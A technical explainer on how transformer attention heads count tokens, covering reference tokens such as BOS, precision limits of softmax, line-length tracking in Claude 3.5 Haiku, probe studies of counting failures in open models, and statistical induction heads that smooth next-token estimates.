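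A model can compute a count from a proportion if it also has the total. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), which translates formulas about counts into transformer weights, uses a head whose scores are all equal. With a BOS token at the start, this head outputs C/(i + 1) at position i, where C is the number of matching tokens so far. Two of these outputs at the same position have the same denominator, so a later layer can determine which count is larger without using i.

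### One token that appears exactly once

A head can also count without knowing the total if every input contains one reference token. Suppose the head gives this token the same score as each of the c matching tokens, and gives all other tokens much lower scores. The softmax denominator then has c + 1 equal terms, and the rest are negligible, so the reference token gets a weight of about 1/(c + 1). If its value vector has a component in a direction that no other value vector uses, the head's output in that direction is proportional to this weight, and a later layer can recover c. BOS is the obvious choice of reference token, but a newline can also work, as it does when Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line.

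| Matching tokens | Weight on the reference | Weight after one more match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 |
| 9 | 0.1000 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0833 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.00990 | 0.00980 | 0.000097 |

The values for c and c + 1 matches differ by 1/((c + 1)(c + 2)), which is close to 1/c² for large c. Distinguishing 100 matches from 101 therefore requires 78 times the precision of distinguishing 10 from 11.

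Giving the reference a higher score helps a head distinguish large counts. If the reference's score is b above that of a matching token, it counts as k = exp(b) matching tokens and gets a weight of k/(c + k). Statisticians call k a pseudo-count, and BOS provides one in models that estimate next-token frequencies. Raising k from 1 to 100 increases the difference in weight between 100 and 101 matches about 26 times, to 0.0025, but shrinks the difference between one match and two from 0.167 to 0.0097. A head separates counts around c best when k is close to c, so a single head can't separate small and large counts equally well.

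Tokens that don't match also add to the denominator. If a thousand of them each score 5 points below a match, they contribute as much as 6.7 matching tokens, so the head counts 10 matches as nearly 17. To keep this error below half a token, the margin between matching and non-matching scores has to be at least ln 2,000, or about 7.6. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as it did for finding the largest item.

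A frozen pattern does not track the number of matches. If an analyst records the pattern on an input with nine matches, the reference token keeps a weight of 1/10 on every later input. The attribution is also misleading on the original input because it assigns the whole signal to the reference token, which is the same in every text, and none to the nine matching tokens, which affect the signal only through the softmax denominator.

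### Turning the weight back into a number

The feed-forward layer receives x = 1/(c + 1) and has to recover the count c = 1/x − 1. The slope of 1/x is −1/x², so around a count of 100 the layer must magnify differences in x about 10,000 times, along with any error in the attention weight. Rounding also limits counting in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, because some neighbouring values of 1/(c + 1) round to the same number once c passes about 180.

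A ReLU neuron outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so a feed-forward layer of these neurons can only approximate the curve 1/x with straight pieces. Yehudai and colleagues use four neurons for each possible count k, which together output k whenever the input lies between 1/(k + ½) and 1/(k − ½). The layer's width is therefore proportional to n, the maximum input length.

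They also state that no narrower design can work, but their proof wrongly assumes that no straight piece can stay within half a unit of the right answer over four neighbouring counts. For example, the line through the exact values for 97 and 100 misses 98 and 99 by only about 0.02. Near a count of c, one straight piece can cover roughly 2√c counts, so a layer needs about √n pieces, or about 100 rather than 10,000 for inputs of 10,000 tokens. The number of pieces still grows with n, so they are still right that a layer of fixed size can't invert the weight accurately at every length.

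A model that chooses its answer from a list of number tokens can do the inversion in its output layer. Each answer's logit can be a different linear function of the reference weight, with the slopes arranged so that each answer has the highest logit over one interval of weights. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) prove in *Counting in Small Transformers* that a single hidden neuron is then enough, because the output layer already has a row for every possible answer. The model no longer needs a wide hidden layer, but it still needs precision because the intervals for large counts are very narrow.

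### CountAttend

Yehudai and colleagues designed CountAttend for a task they call Query Count, in which the model must report how many times the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. The last token serves as the reference and attends to all c of its occurrences, including itself, so each gets a weight of about 1/c. The position embedding gives the last token a component that no other token has. This component has size 1/c after the weighted sum, and the feed-forward layer inverts that value to get c.

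A head can instead compute a histogram by giving all tokens equal scores, which averages their embeddings. If the embeddings are mutually orthogonal, the average contains each token's frequency in a separate direction. Orthogonality requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. CountAttend needs far fewer, because its embeddings only have to be distinguishable. If all embeddings have length 1 and J is the largest dot product between two different tokens' embeddings, the scores for an input of n tokens must be multiplied by at least ln(2n)/(1 − J) to keep the error below half a token. For 1,000 tokens and J = 0.5, the factor is about 15.

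CountAttend is a construction with hand-chosen weights. Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers to count, with embeddings of 16 to 64 dimensions and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error rose steadily with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Larger embeddings, more layers and more heads only postponed this. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed on longer ones. These results fit the theory's account of crowded embeddings, but the researchers did not examine the attention patterns, so it isn't known whether any of the models learned something like CountAttend.

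### Adding BOS to a small transformer

Behrens and colleagues looked inside their trained models. They trained the models to label every token in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that A, B, D, D, B, B becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The sequences had 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. Each model had one attention head and one feed-forward layer, with no causal mask and no position embeddings. They varied the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 128 and trained each combination five times.

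They distinguish two strategies. In relation-based counting, the head compares each token with all the others, and the result appears along one direction that a single hidden neuron can read. In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer has a neuron for each letter of the alphabet that measures how much of that letter the attention output contains.

| Attention | One hidden neuron | At least 32 hidden neurons |
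|---|---|---|
| Without softmax | near 100% | near 100% |
| With softmax | fails | near 100% |
| With softmax and BOS | near 100% | near 100% |

(The results are the best runs with embeddings of at least 32 dimensions.)

The middle row shows the obstacle from the start of this section. One neuron can read the count only if it appears along a direction shared by all letters. But if every token has the same component in that direction, so does any weighted average of them. Adding a BOS token with a different component lets the average vary with the attention weights. CountAttend doesn't need BOS because the position embedding marks the query token, whereas in these models the query token looks like any other copy of its letter. With 32 hidden neurons, the softmax model can measure each letter's share separately, and because every sequence has 10 tokens, the share determines the count.

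In the hand-built version with BOS, the BOS token and every matching token score 1 and all other tokens score 0. For a letter that occurs k times among 10 tokens, the weight on BOS is

e / ((k + 1)e + (10 − k))

where e is about 2.718. This is 0.188 for one occurrence, 0.168 for two and 0.091 for ten. The tokens that don't match take a good deal of weight, which does no harm while the length is fixed. On sequences of varying length, the same head would confuse extra non-matching tokens with extra matches.

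The best trained model with two hidden neurons reached 99.9 percent accuracy, and its BOS weight took a different value for each count. When Behrens and colleagues fed its feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of embeddings, the predicted count depended on the share of BOS and hardly at all on which letters made up the rest. Unlike in the construction, each token attended less to its own copies than to other letters, so the BOS weight should rise with the count instead of falling. The head in effect counts the letters that differ from the token, which works equally well if every sequence has ten letters.

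The softmax also lets these models use fewer dimensions. Without it, the one-neuron construction needs about 30 dimensions for 32 letters, because any overlap between two letters' embeddings adds to the count. A low softmax temperature makes the weight on partly overlapping letters negligible, so about 7 dimensions are enough.

### Counting ones between brackets

In *Contextual Counting* (2024), Golkar, Bietti and colleagues used longer sequences and larger counts. Each input has 512 tokens, mostly zeros and ones, and square brackets mark four regions. The model must count the ones in each region. An encoder layer with one head processes the sequence, and a decoder head then outputs the count for each region in turn. In most experiments the decoder had no feed-forward layer.

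The best model, which had a causal mask in the encoder, a BOS token and no position embeddings, reached close to 100 percent accuracy. The encoder first has to mark each 1 with its region, and it can do this from the proportion of attention weight on opening brackets. Each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If opening and closing brackets get equal scores, the opening ones receive all the weight in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third, 4/7 in the fourth, and half between regions.

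The decoder head for a region then attends to the ones in that region and to BOS. For n ones, its output is

n · a₁ · v₁ + a_BOS · v_BOS

where a₁ is the weight on each 1, a_BOS is the weight on BOS, and the two v terms are the contributions of their values to the logits of all possible answers. One contribution rises with the size of the answer and the other falls. As n grows, the balance shifts from BOS to the ones, and the peak of the sum moves to a larger number. Golkar and colleagues found that this formula closely matches the trained model's output. The peak becomes wider as n grows, as one would expect when neighbouring counts produce ever more similar weights.

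Without BOS, some models used other tokens as the reference. The most accurate of these models used the closing brackets, and every training input had four of them. That model still worked when the researchers shortened the input to 300 tokens, but it failed when they removed one region. Another model used the zeros, which make up about half of each input. It failed on shorter inputs but still worked on inputs with three regions.

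The formula k/(c + k) predicts these failures. If k falls from 4 to 3, 30 ones produce the same reference weight that 40 ones produced in training, because 3/33 equals 4/44. Every count would come out a third too high, whatever score the brackets receive. A head can therefore count accurately on the training data without a reliable reference.

### Counts that language models represent but do not output

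Yehudai and colleagues also asked four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters how often a number occurs in a list. The models' errors grew with the length of the list, which the researchers took as support for their theory. But these tests used at most eight distinct tokens, far fewer than the models' embedding dimensions, so crowded embeddings probably didn't cause the errors. A more general objection, raised in work from 2026, is that a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to compute the count.

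In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families how many times "apple" appears in a list. One list had ten apples, and another had nine apples and a banana.

| Model | Ten apples | Nine apples and a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 |
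| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 |

Venkatesh then fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the count from the residual stream at the last token, using lists of 3 to 15 apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained over 99 percent of the variation in the count at every layer after the embedding. They also worked well in the other two models that failed on ten apples, including at the layers where the wrong answer took over.

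A feed-forward layer 85 to 93 percent of the way through these models produced that answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, it changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. Removing its output changed the wrong answer for some of these lengths, but never to the right one. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the layer's output with an average from other prompts changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. Separating the words with commas eliminated the error in that model.

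The evidence that a late layer overrides the answer is good, but what the probes detected is less clear. The prompts grew by one token with each apple, so a probe could predict the count from prompt length alone. The banana test makes this a serious possibility, because no model gave the correct answer of 9 and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) varied text length independently of the count, and probes still recovered the count almost perfectly in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models. The directions that encoded the count were nearly orthogonal to the output matrix's rows for the digits. But the probes used activations averaged over the positions where the counted word occurred, while the model answers from the last position, so the count may not have reached that position.

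Garcia's attempted repairs suggest that this is part of the problem. Retraining only the digit rows in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among digits, but left it at zero in free generation. A small update to the attention layers' query and value matrices raised accuracy in free generation from 7.2 to about 96 percent. That update may have improved how heads carry an existing count to the last position, or taught the model a new way to count.

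Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven larger models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true number in 85 to 96 percent of cases. Two Qwen models often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1-70B almost always answered too low. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward layer corrected 20 to 25 percent of the odd-length errors in those Qwen models but only about 5 percent in Gemma 2-27B, which makes similar errors. Asking models to write out the items before answering removed nearly all errors in the three models tested that way.

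None of these experiments tests whether the weight on a reference token carries the count. Venkatesh reports that attention does not explain the failures, because it was spread about equally over the words with and without the banana. That measurement left out BOS, the token whose weight would carry the signal, although BOS drew the most attention at every layer. (Heads often use BOS as an attention sink, so a large weight there is no sign of counting in itself.)

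*When More Becomes Less* (2026) comes closer by measuring attention to a block of repeated words. In three models that predict the next token, the weight on each repeated word fell as the number of repeats rose, while the total weight on the block grew. A reference token with a fixed score would produce this pattern, with a weight of 1/(c + k) on each word and c/(c + k) on the block. But any head with fairly constant scores and other tokens to attend to would also produce it, whether or not a later layer used the weights to count.

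## Tracking line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines wrapped at a fixed width. A language model continuing such a text has to break lines at the same width, although the text doesn't state the width and tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Unlike the list-counting experiments, the paper traces a count from the attention weights that produce it to the prediction that depends on it.

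In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters and leaves room for 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with its space, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it on the same line.

The researchers stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

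### A toy head that counts

Gurnee and colleagues begin with a toy model that has a single head. By default, the head puts all its weight on the last newline. Each token since then takes a fixed share a, so after j tokens the newline keeps 1 − aj. The newline's value is zero. The other tokens' values all point in the same direction, and their lengths are proportional to the number of characters in the token. The size of the output is therefore

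a × (number of characters since the newline)

With a = 0.1 and three tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters, the newline keeps 0.7 of the weight and the output has size 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. A fourth token of 3 characters lowers the newline's weight to 0.6 and raises the output to 1.8. At the tenth token the newline has no weight left, so the head can't count any further. A smaller a would extend the range, but each token would then change the output less.

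The toy model specifies weights, not scores. The scores follow from the log ratio of two weights: the newline must score ln(1/a − j) higher than each of the other tokens. For a = 0.1, this gives:

| Tokens since the newline | Newline's weight | Newline's lead in score | Newline's weight if the lead stayed at 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
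| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | minus infinity | 0.47 |

With a constant lead, the newline would behave like the reference token in the previous section, and its weight would fall more and more slowly. To count in equal steps, the head has to lower the newline's relative score as the line goes on. Position information could do this, because the newline gets further away with every token. (A softmax can't reach the exact zero in the last row, only come close to it.)

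Freezing the attention pattern correctly attributes the toy head's output to the tokens, since each contributes 0.1 times its length. But it attributes nothing to the newline, which determines where the count starts. If an analyst replaced the newline with a space, the frozen pattern would still produce the old count, whereas the real head's spare weight would have to go elsewhere.

### The heads in the first layer

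Five heads in the model's first layer matter most for the count. One attends to the previous token. The other four use the newline as an attention sink, as the toy head does. Each keeps its attention there for a different number of tokens before spreading it over recent ones.

One of these heads attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The newline's value isn't zero, unlike in the toy model. While the head attends to the newline, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and works against counts of 30 to 80. Once the newline has no weight, the output defaults to a count of about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. In between, the output mixes the two, because a head always outputs a weighted average.

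The heads correct for token length in both their OV circuits and their attention weights. When one head attends to tokens shorter than 4 characters, its OV output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35, and when it attends to tokens of 5 or more characters, the output shifts towards higher counts. Most of the heads also attend more to longer tokens, so long tokens reduce the newline's weight faster than short ones do. The newline's weight therefore depends on the number of characters as well as the number of tokens.

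### Adding coarse heads together

Once the newline has lost its weight, a head of this kind can't distinguish the fifteenth token of a line from the thirtieth. Several heads with different ranges can. Suppose head A's output rises from 0 to 1 between the 4th and 8th tokens, head B's between the 8th and 16th, and head C's between the 16th and 32nd. (These ranges are invented.)

| Tokens since the newline | Head A | Head B | Head C |
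|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If each head writes in its own direction, the sum moves first along A's direction, then B's, then C's. Each head covers a short straight line, but their sum traces a bent path with a separate point for every position from 4 to 32.

Gurnee and colleagues found a smoother version of this path in the model. Each first-layer head's output lies close to a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. When they averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among the averages. A single straight line would store so many counts poorly, because it would need either very long vectors for the large counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts.

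Heads in the second layer also read this first estimate and refine it. The summed outputs of the five first-layer heads predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, meaning they account for 93 percent of its variation. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The count is still rough after the second layer. Probes trained to read it from the residual stream there had a typical error of 5 characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits. The representation becomes more precise in the next layers.

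### Comparing the count with the width

The model also needs the width of the earlier lines. It seems to count the characters between consecutive newlines in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads, and it stores the result at the newline that ends each line. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how it combines the widths of several lines.

Later heads, called boundary heads, compare the current character count, carried by the query, with the line width, carried by the key at the newline. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's QK circuit rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The score for the newline therefore peaks when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. QK attribution helped the researchers find this mechanism by pairing a query feature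 for a count of 35 to 50 with a key feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

Because the model represents 150 counts in only a few dimensions, a count also partly matches some widths that are far too large or too small. Gurnee and colleagues note that the softmax makes the heads robust to these partial matches. Suppose a true match gives the newline a score of 6, a false match gives it 1, and 50 other tokens score 0. The newline gets 89 percent of the weight with a true match and 5 percent with a false one, so the weight falls by a factor of about 17 when the score falls by a factor of 6.

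The newline's value vector can't change as the line fills up, because the causal mask prevents the newline from attending to later tokens. The attention weight on the newline does change, and it gives later layers a signal of how close the boundary is. Freezing a boundary head's attention pattern partway through a line would therefore also freeze its estimate of the remaining space.

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its weight on the newline rises and then falls. One such head produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model distinguishes such cases by using sets of about three heads whose responses peak at different distances from the boundary. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, as expected of a fixed vector multiplied by a varying weight, but the sum of their outputs is a two-dimensional curve of evenly spaced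 points.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed them. Deleting the character-count dimensions from one early layer raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. As a baseline, they deleted random sets of the same number of dimensions.

They also changed the count at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt. In three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they altered only the six dimensions that hold the curve. Deleting or swapping the estimate of the remaining characters had similar effects.

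The edits are good evidence that the model relies on the count, but less direct evidence for how the heads produce it, since they change the count rather than the attention that builds it. The evidence for what individual heads do comes mainly from their weights, their attention patterns and how well their summed outputs predict the count.

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in git diffs, which list changes to code, some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. The line's real content starts after that marker, so it makes sense to count from there. In another experiment, inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length made these heads split their attention between it and the newline, and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

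They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately from 0.79 and left it as the top prediction. The few that lowered it much more were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||", and strings that drew more attention away from the earlier newline tended to have a larger effect. This correlation alone could have another cause, because code symbols might make a line break less likely for reasons unrelated to counting. But "@@" also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two texts was shorter. If the part after the "@@" was longer than the other text, the model correctly chose the other text, which fits a count that restarts at the marker.

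Other models also track line position, but not always in the same layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested open models on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2 models predicted 71 to 78 percent of line breaks correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 percent. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 64 percent and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20. Position in the line was easiest to read after the second layer in all seven models probed, and at about the eleventh layer in Gemma-2 9B. The study didn't examine individual heads, so it doesn't show whether these models also use the newline as a sink.

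### One head with several jobs

The heads' names come from the line-breaking task, but ordinary text contains much else. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to look at one of the heads that compute line width, and found that it does three things:

- From a newline, it attends to the previous newline, as the earlier work had found.
- From the second part of a split year, it attends to the first. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
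- From a later part of a split word, it attends to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the three are unlikely to be a single operation. A stronger test would be to split the head into three simpler heads and check that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues propose this test but have not done it.

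The behaviours don't compete directly for attention, because the softmax runs separately for each query and a newline is never also the end of a year. But they share the head's matrices, so removing the head to study line breaking would also disturb its handling of years and long words. Even a correct list of behaviours can be imprecise. Judging by the features involved, the head should link the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

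Many attention heads seem to have several unrelated roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 percent do. A label such as "line-width head" is therefore best read as describing what the head does in one task.

A single-task label can also be too narrow for a head that does only one kind of thing. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given number of words. They found three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its target length. The three heads' ranges overlap, like those of the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each target length in the keys lines up with a matching position in the queries. All three heads share one set of keys, so their different ranges must come from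 their queries.

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for strong output from these heads and found it near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells, where the model has to infer the length from context. The name "sentence-length heads" would have fit the first experiment, but it would be misleading because the heads are also active in these other kinds of text.

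The head may also be the wrong unit to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components without treating heads as boundaries, and finds that the components in attention layers usually span several heads. Even simple behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, were spread across heads. Luger and colleagues don't consider the line-breaking heads an example of this, because each head makes sense on its own, even though the count needs all of them.

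## Estimating next-token frequencies in Markov sequences

A softmax head that attends equally to all matching tokens outputs their average, which loses the number of matches. This average is most of what a model needs to estimate how often each token follows the current one. Researchers study this task with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last few tokens. In a first-order chain, these probabilities depend only on the current token, so a table with one row of probabilities per token describes the chain.

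Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three possible tokens. They drew each row of a chain's transition table from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all sets of probabilities that sum to one equally likely. Because the table changes with every sequence, memorising one doesn't help, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

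### Matching and averaging

Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A B A C A. The three earlier As were followed by B, B and C, so the observed frequencies after A are 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Edelman and colleagues show that two attention layers with one head each can compute this:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that token into a separate part of its residual stream. The second position then holds a B and a record that an A preceded it.
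2. In the second layer, the last position's query is its own token, A, and the keys are the stored predecessors. The second, fifth and seventh positions all follow an A, so they get the same high score.
3. The softmax gives each of these positions a third of the weight. Their values hold their own tokens, B, B and C, so the weighted sum is 2/3 B and 1/3 C.

This circuit is called a statistical induction head. Elhage and colleagues earlier described ordinary induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The statistical version averages over all previous occurrences.

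A frozen pattern keeps a third of the weight on each of the same three positions, whatever tokens precede them. If the first token changes from A to C, the second position no longer follows an A, and the correct frequencies become 1/2 and 1/2, but the frozen head still outputs 2/3 and 1/3.

### How the head forms in training

Early in training, the models predicted all tokens with equal probability. They then learned to use unigram statistics, or how often each token had occurred in the sequence. The loss stayed near the unigram level for a long time, then dropped suddenly, almost to the best achievable value, as the models began to use bigram statistics, the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens. By the end, the attention patterns matched the two-layer construction. The loss of a one-layer model never showed this sudden drop.

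The unigram solution seems to delay learning of the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which unigram statistics carried no information, the models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. On chains that depend on the last two tokens, models with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with statistics of three-token groups. Models with one head per layer never progressed beyond bigram statistics.

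Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain why the jump from unigrams to bigrams is so abrupt in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. In a simplified transformer, they found that the jump depends on how strongly the first layer favours the previous token and how strongly the second layer favours positions whose stored token matches the current one. Each preference is of little use while the other is near zero. Weak statistical biases in the data slowly strengthen both, and once they are strong enough, the softmax makes attention much more selective and the loss falls steeply. The theory predicts that the waiting time grows roughly as N/log N for sequences of length N. Experiments confirmed this for the simplified model and a more ordinary transformer, but the prediction doesn't cover more sophisticated optimisers.

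Training on a new chain for every sequence also matters. When Gibson and colleagues reused a fixed set of chains with ten possible tokens, models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them instead of learning to estimate frequencies. In models that had fully memorised the chains, the second layer attended almost evenly across the sequence and averaged a code for each pair of tokens, and a feed-forward layer used the average to identify the chain. When the average was replaced with one from another chain's sequence, the model predicted using that other chain's transition probabilities. With more chains, up to an estimated 7,000, the models first learned to estimate frequencies but would eventually switch to memorising. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) also found a threshold in the number of chains, and another in model size. A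 single chain was enough for models to learn to estimate frequencies if its tokens were randomly relabelled for each sequence.

### Adding BOS to every count

Plain counting is unreliable when there are few matches. If the current token has occurred only once before, the head gives whatever followed it a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Statisticians avoid this by smoothing, which moves some probability to continuations that haven't occurred yet. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that an induction head can smooth its estimates within its softmax.

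Their construction handles chains that depend on the last k tokens, called the context. In the first layer, k heads copy the k preceding tokens to each position. In the second layer, a single head compares the current context with the context before each earlier token, and adds β to the score for every place in which the two agree. BOS gets a fixed score, κ. With V possible tokens, the probability of token m is

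P(m) = [exp(κ)/V + Σⱼ exp(βj) Nⱼ(m)] / [exp(κ) + Σⱼ exp(βj) Nⱼ]

Here j runs from 0 to k. Nⱼ(m) is the number of earlier occurrences of m whose context agrees with the current one in exactly j places, and Nⱼ is the total for all tokens. The bottom line is the softmax denominator. (The full version allows a different β for each place in the context.)

The BOS term adds exp(κ)/V to the numerator for every token, which acts as a constant added to every count. Suppose there are three possible tokens, A, B and C, and two exact matches, both followed by A. Let β be so large that only exact matches count, and let BOS be worth three of them, which means that its score is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher. The denominator then equals five exact matches:

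| Contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact matches | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BOS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plain counting, without BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are Bayes-optimal under a uniform Dirichlet prior, meaning that no other prediction from the same evidence has a lower expected loss. Let p be the unknown probability of A. Smaller values of p leave more ways to divide the remaining probability between B and C, so the prior density of p is 2(1 − p). The chance of two As in a row is the average of p² under this density, which is 1/6. The chance of three is the average of p³, which is 1/10. Given two As, the probability of a third is (1/10)/(1/6), or 0.6. Nothing distinguishes B from C, so they share the remaining 0.4 equally.

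More generally, under a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter α (α = 1 is the uniform case), the optimal estimate is (N(m) + α)/(N + αV), where N(m) and N count exact matches. In the limit of large β, a head computes this estimate exactly if BOS gets as much attention weight as αV exact matches.

The weight on BOS falls as matches accumulate, as does the weight on a reference token used for counting. In the three-token example, it falls from 60 percent with two matches to 3 percent with a hundred. Unlike in counting, no later layer has to recover the number of matches.

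Deleting BOS raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 1, because the two matches then share all the attention weight. Attribution with a frozen attention pattern instead assigns 0.2 of the original 0.6 to BOS, which misleadingly suggests that BOS makes A more likely.

### Partial matches

If β is finite, earlier contexts that agree only partly with the current one also receive weight. Each disagreement multiplies the weight by exp(−β), but partial matches are usually far more common than exact ones. With five equally likely tokens and two-token contexts, 100 earlier positions would contain about 4 exact matches, 32 contexts that agree in one place and 64 that agree in neither. Without BOS, the total weight on each group is:

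| β | Both places agree | One agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 2.4 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| 4.4 | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |
| very large | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0 the head attends equally to every position and outputs unigram frequencies. At very large β it counts only exact matches. At intermediate β it mixes estimates from contexts of different lengths. An exact match has weight exp(2β), which equals 1 + 2γ + γ², where γ = exp(β) − 1. The 1 contributes to the unigram frequencies, each γ to the frequencies after one of the two context tokens, and γ² to the frequencies after both.

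Language models used such mixtures long before transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing combines the frequencies for contexts of every length in fixed proportions, and Katz back-off uses the longest context that has occurred before. The induction head resembles both. Its proportions depend on how many matches of each kind the sequence contains, and if there are no exact matches, it relies on the partial ones. Unlike the two older methods, it also uses contexts that match the older token but not the more recent one.

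The shares in the table don't depend on the length of the sequence, because all three groups grow together. This head therefore avoids the dispersion that affects a head meant to select a single maximum. But the best β does depend on length, since a long sequence has enough exact matches that partial ones add little to the estimate. For chains like these with a uniform prior, an approximate formula from D'Angelo and colleagues gives a β of 2.4 for 100 earlier positions and 4.4 for 1,000. No fixed β suits both lengths, but a fixed BOS term can, because the constant in the optimal estimate is the same at every length.

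### Trained models and classical smoothing

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on chains with five possible tokens and two-token contexts. They measured how far each model's predictions were from the chain's true probabilities. Most of their analysis uses a "disentangled" transformer, which has no feed-forward layers and keeps each head's output in a separate part of the residual stream.

In the first set of chains, the rows of the table were independent, so adding one to every count is optimal. Without BOS, a hand-built model with β set to 100 did as badly as plain counting on short sequences, but adjusting β to the sequence length brought it close to the optimum. Trained models also came close, and they spread their attention over exact and partial matches, using the partial matches for smoothing. With BOS, even the hand-built model with β at 100 was nearly optimal. Trained models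 then put almost all their weight on exact matches and BOS, and did not use partial matches for smoothing.

In the second set, contexts that ended in the same token had similar rows, so partial matches were informative. The trained models attended to partial matches even with BOS available, and they clearly beat every rule that adds a fixed constant to the counts. A hand-built model with two trainable parameters, one β for each position in the context, did as well as the fully trained ones. The trained disentangled models gave more weight to a match on the recent token than to a match on the older one, which fits how the chains were generated. A standard two-layer transformer, with feed-forward layers and learned embeddings, showed the same attention patterns.

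The training setup made the mechanism easier to learn. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the BOS embedding to a neutral vector that represents all tokens equally, so BOS added the same amount to every token by design, and training determined how much weight it received. In the disentangled model trained without BOS, the first-layer heads started out copying the preceding tokens. The evidence for the mechanism is that attention patterns and learned weights match the theory. A more direct test would be to block attention to BOS in a trained model and see whether its predictions revert to plain counting.

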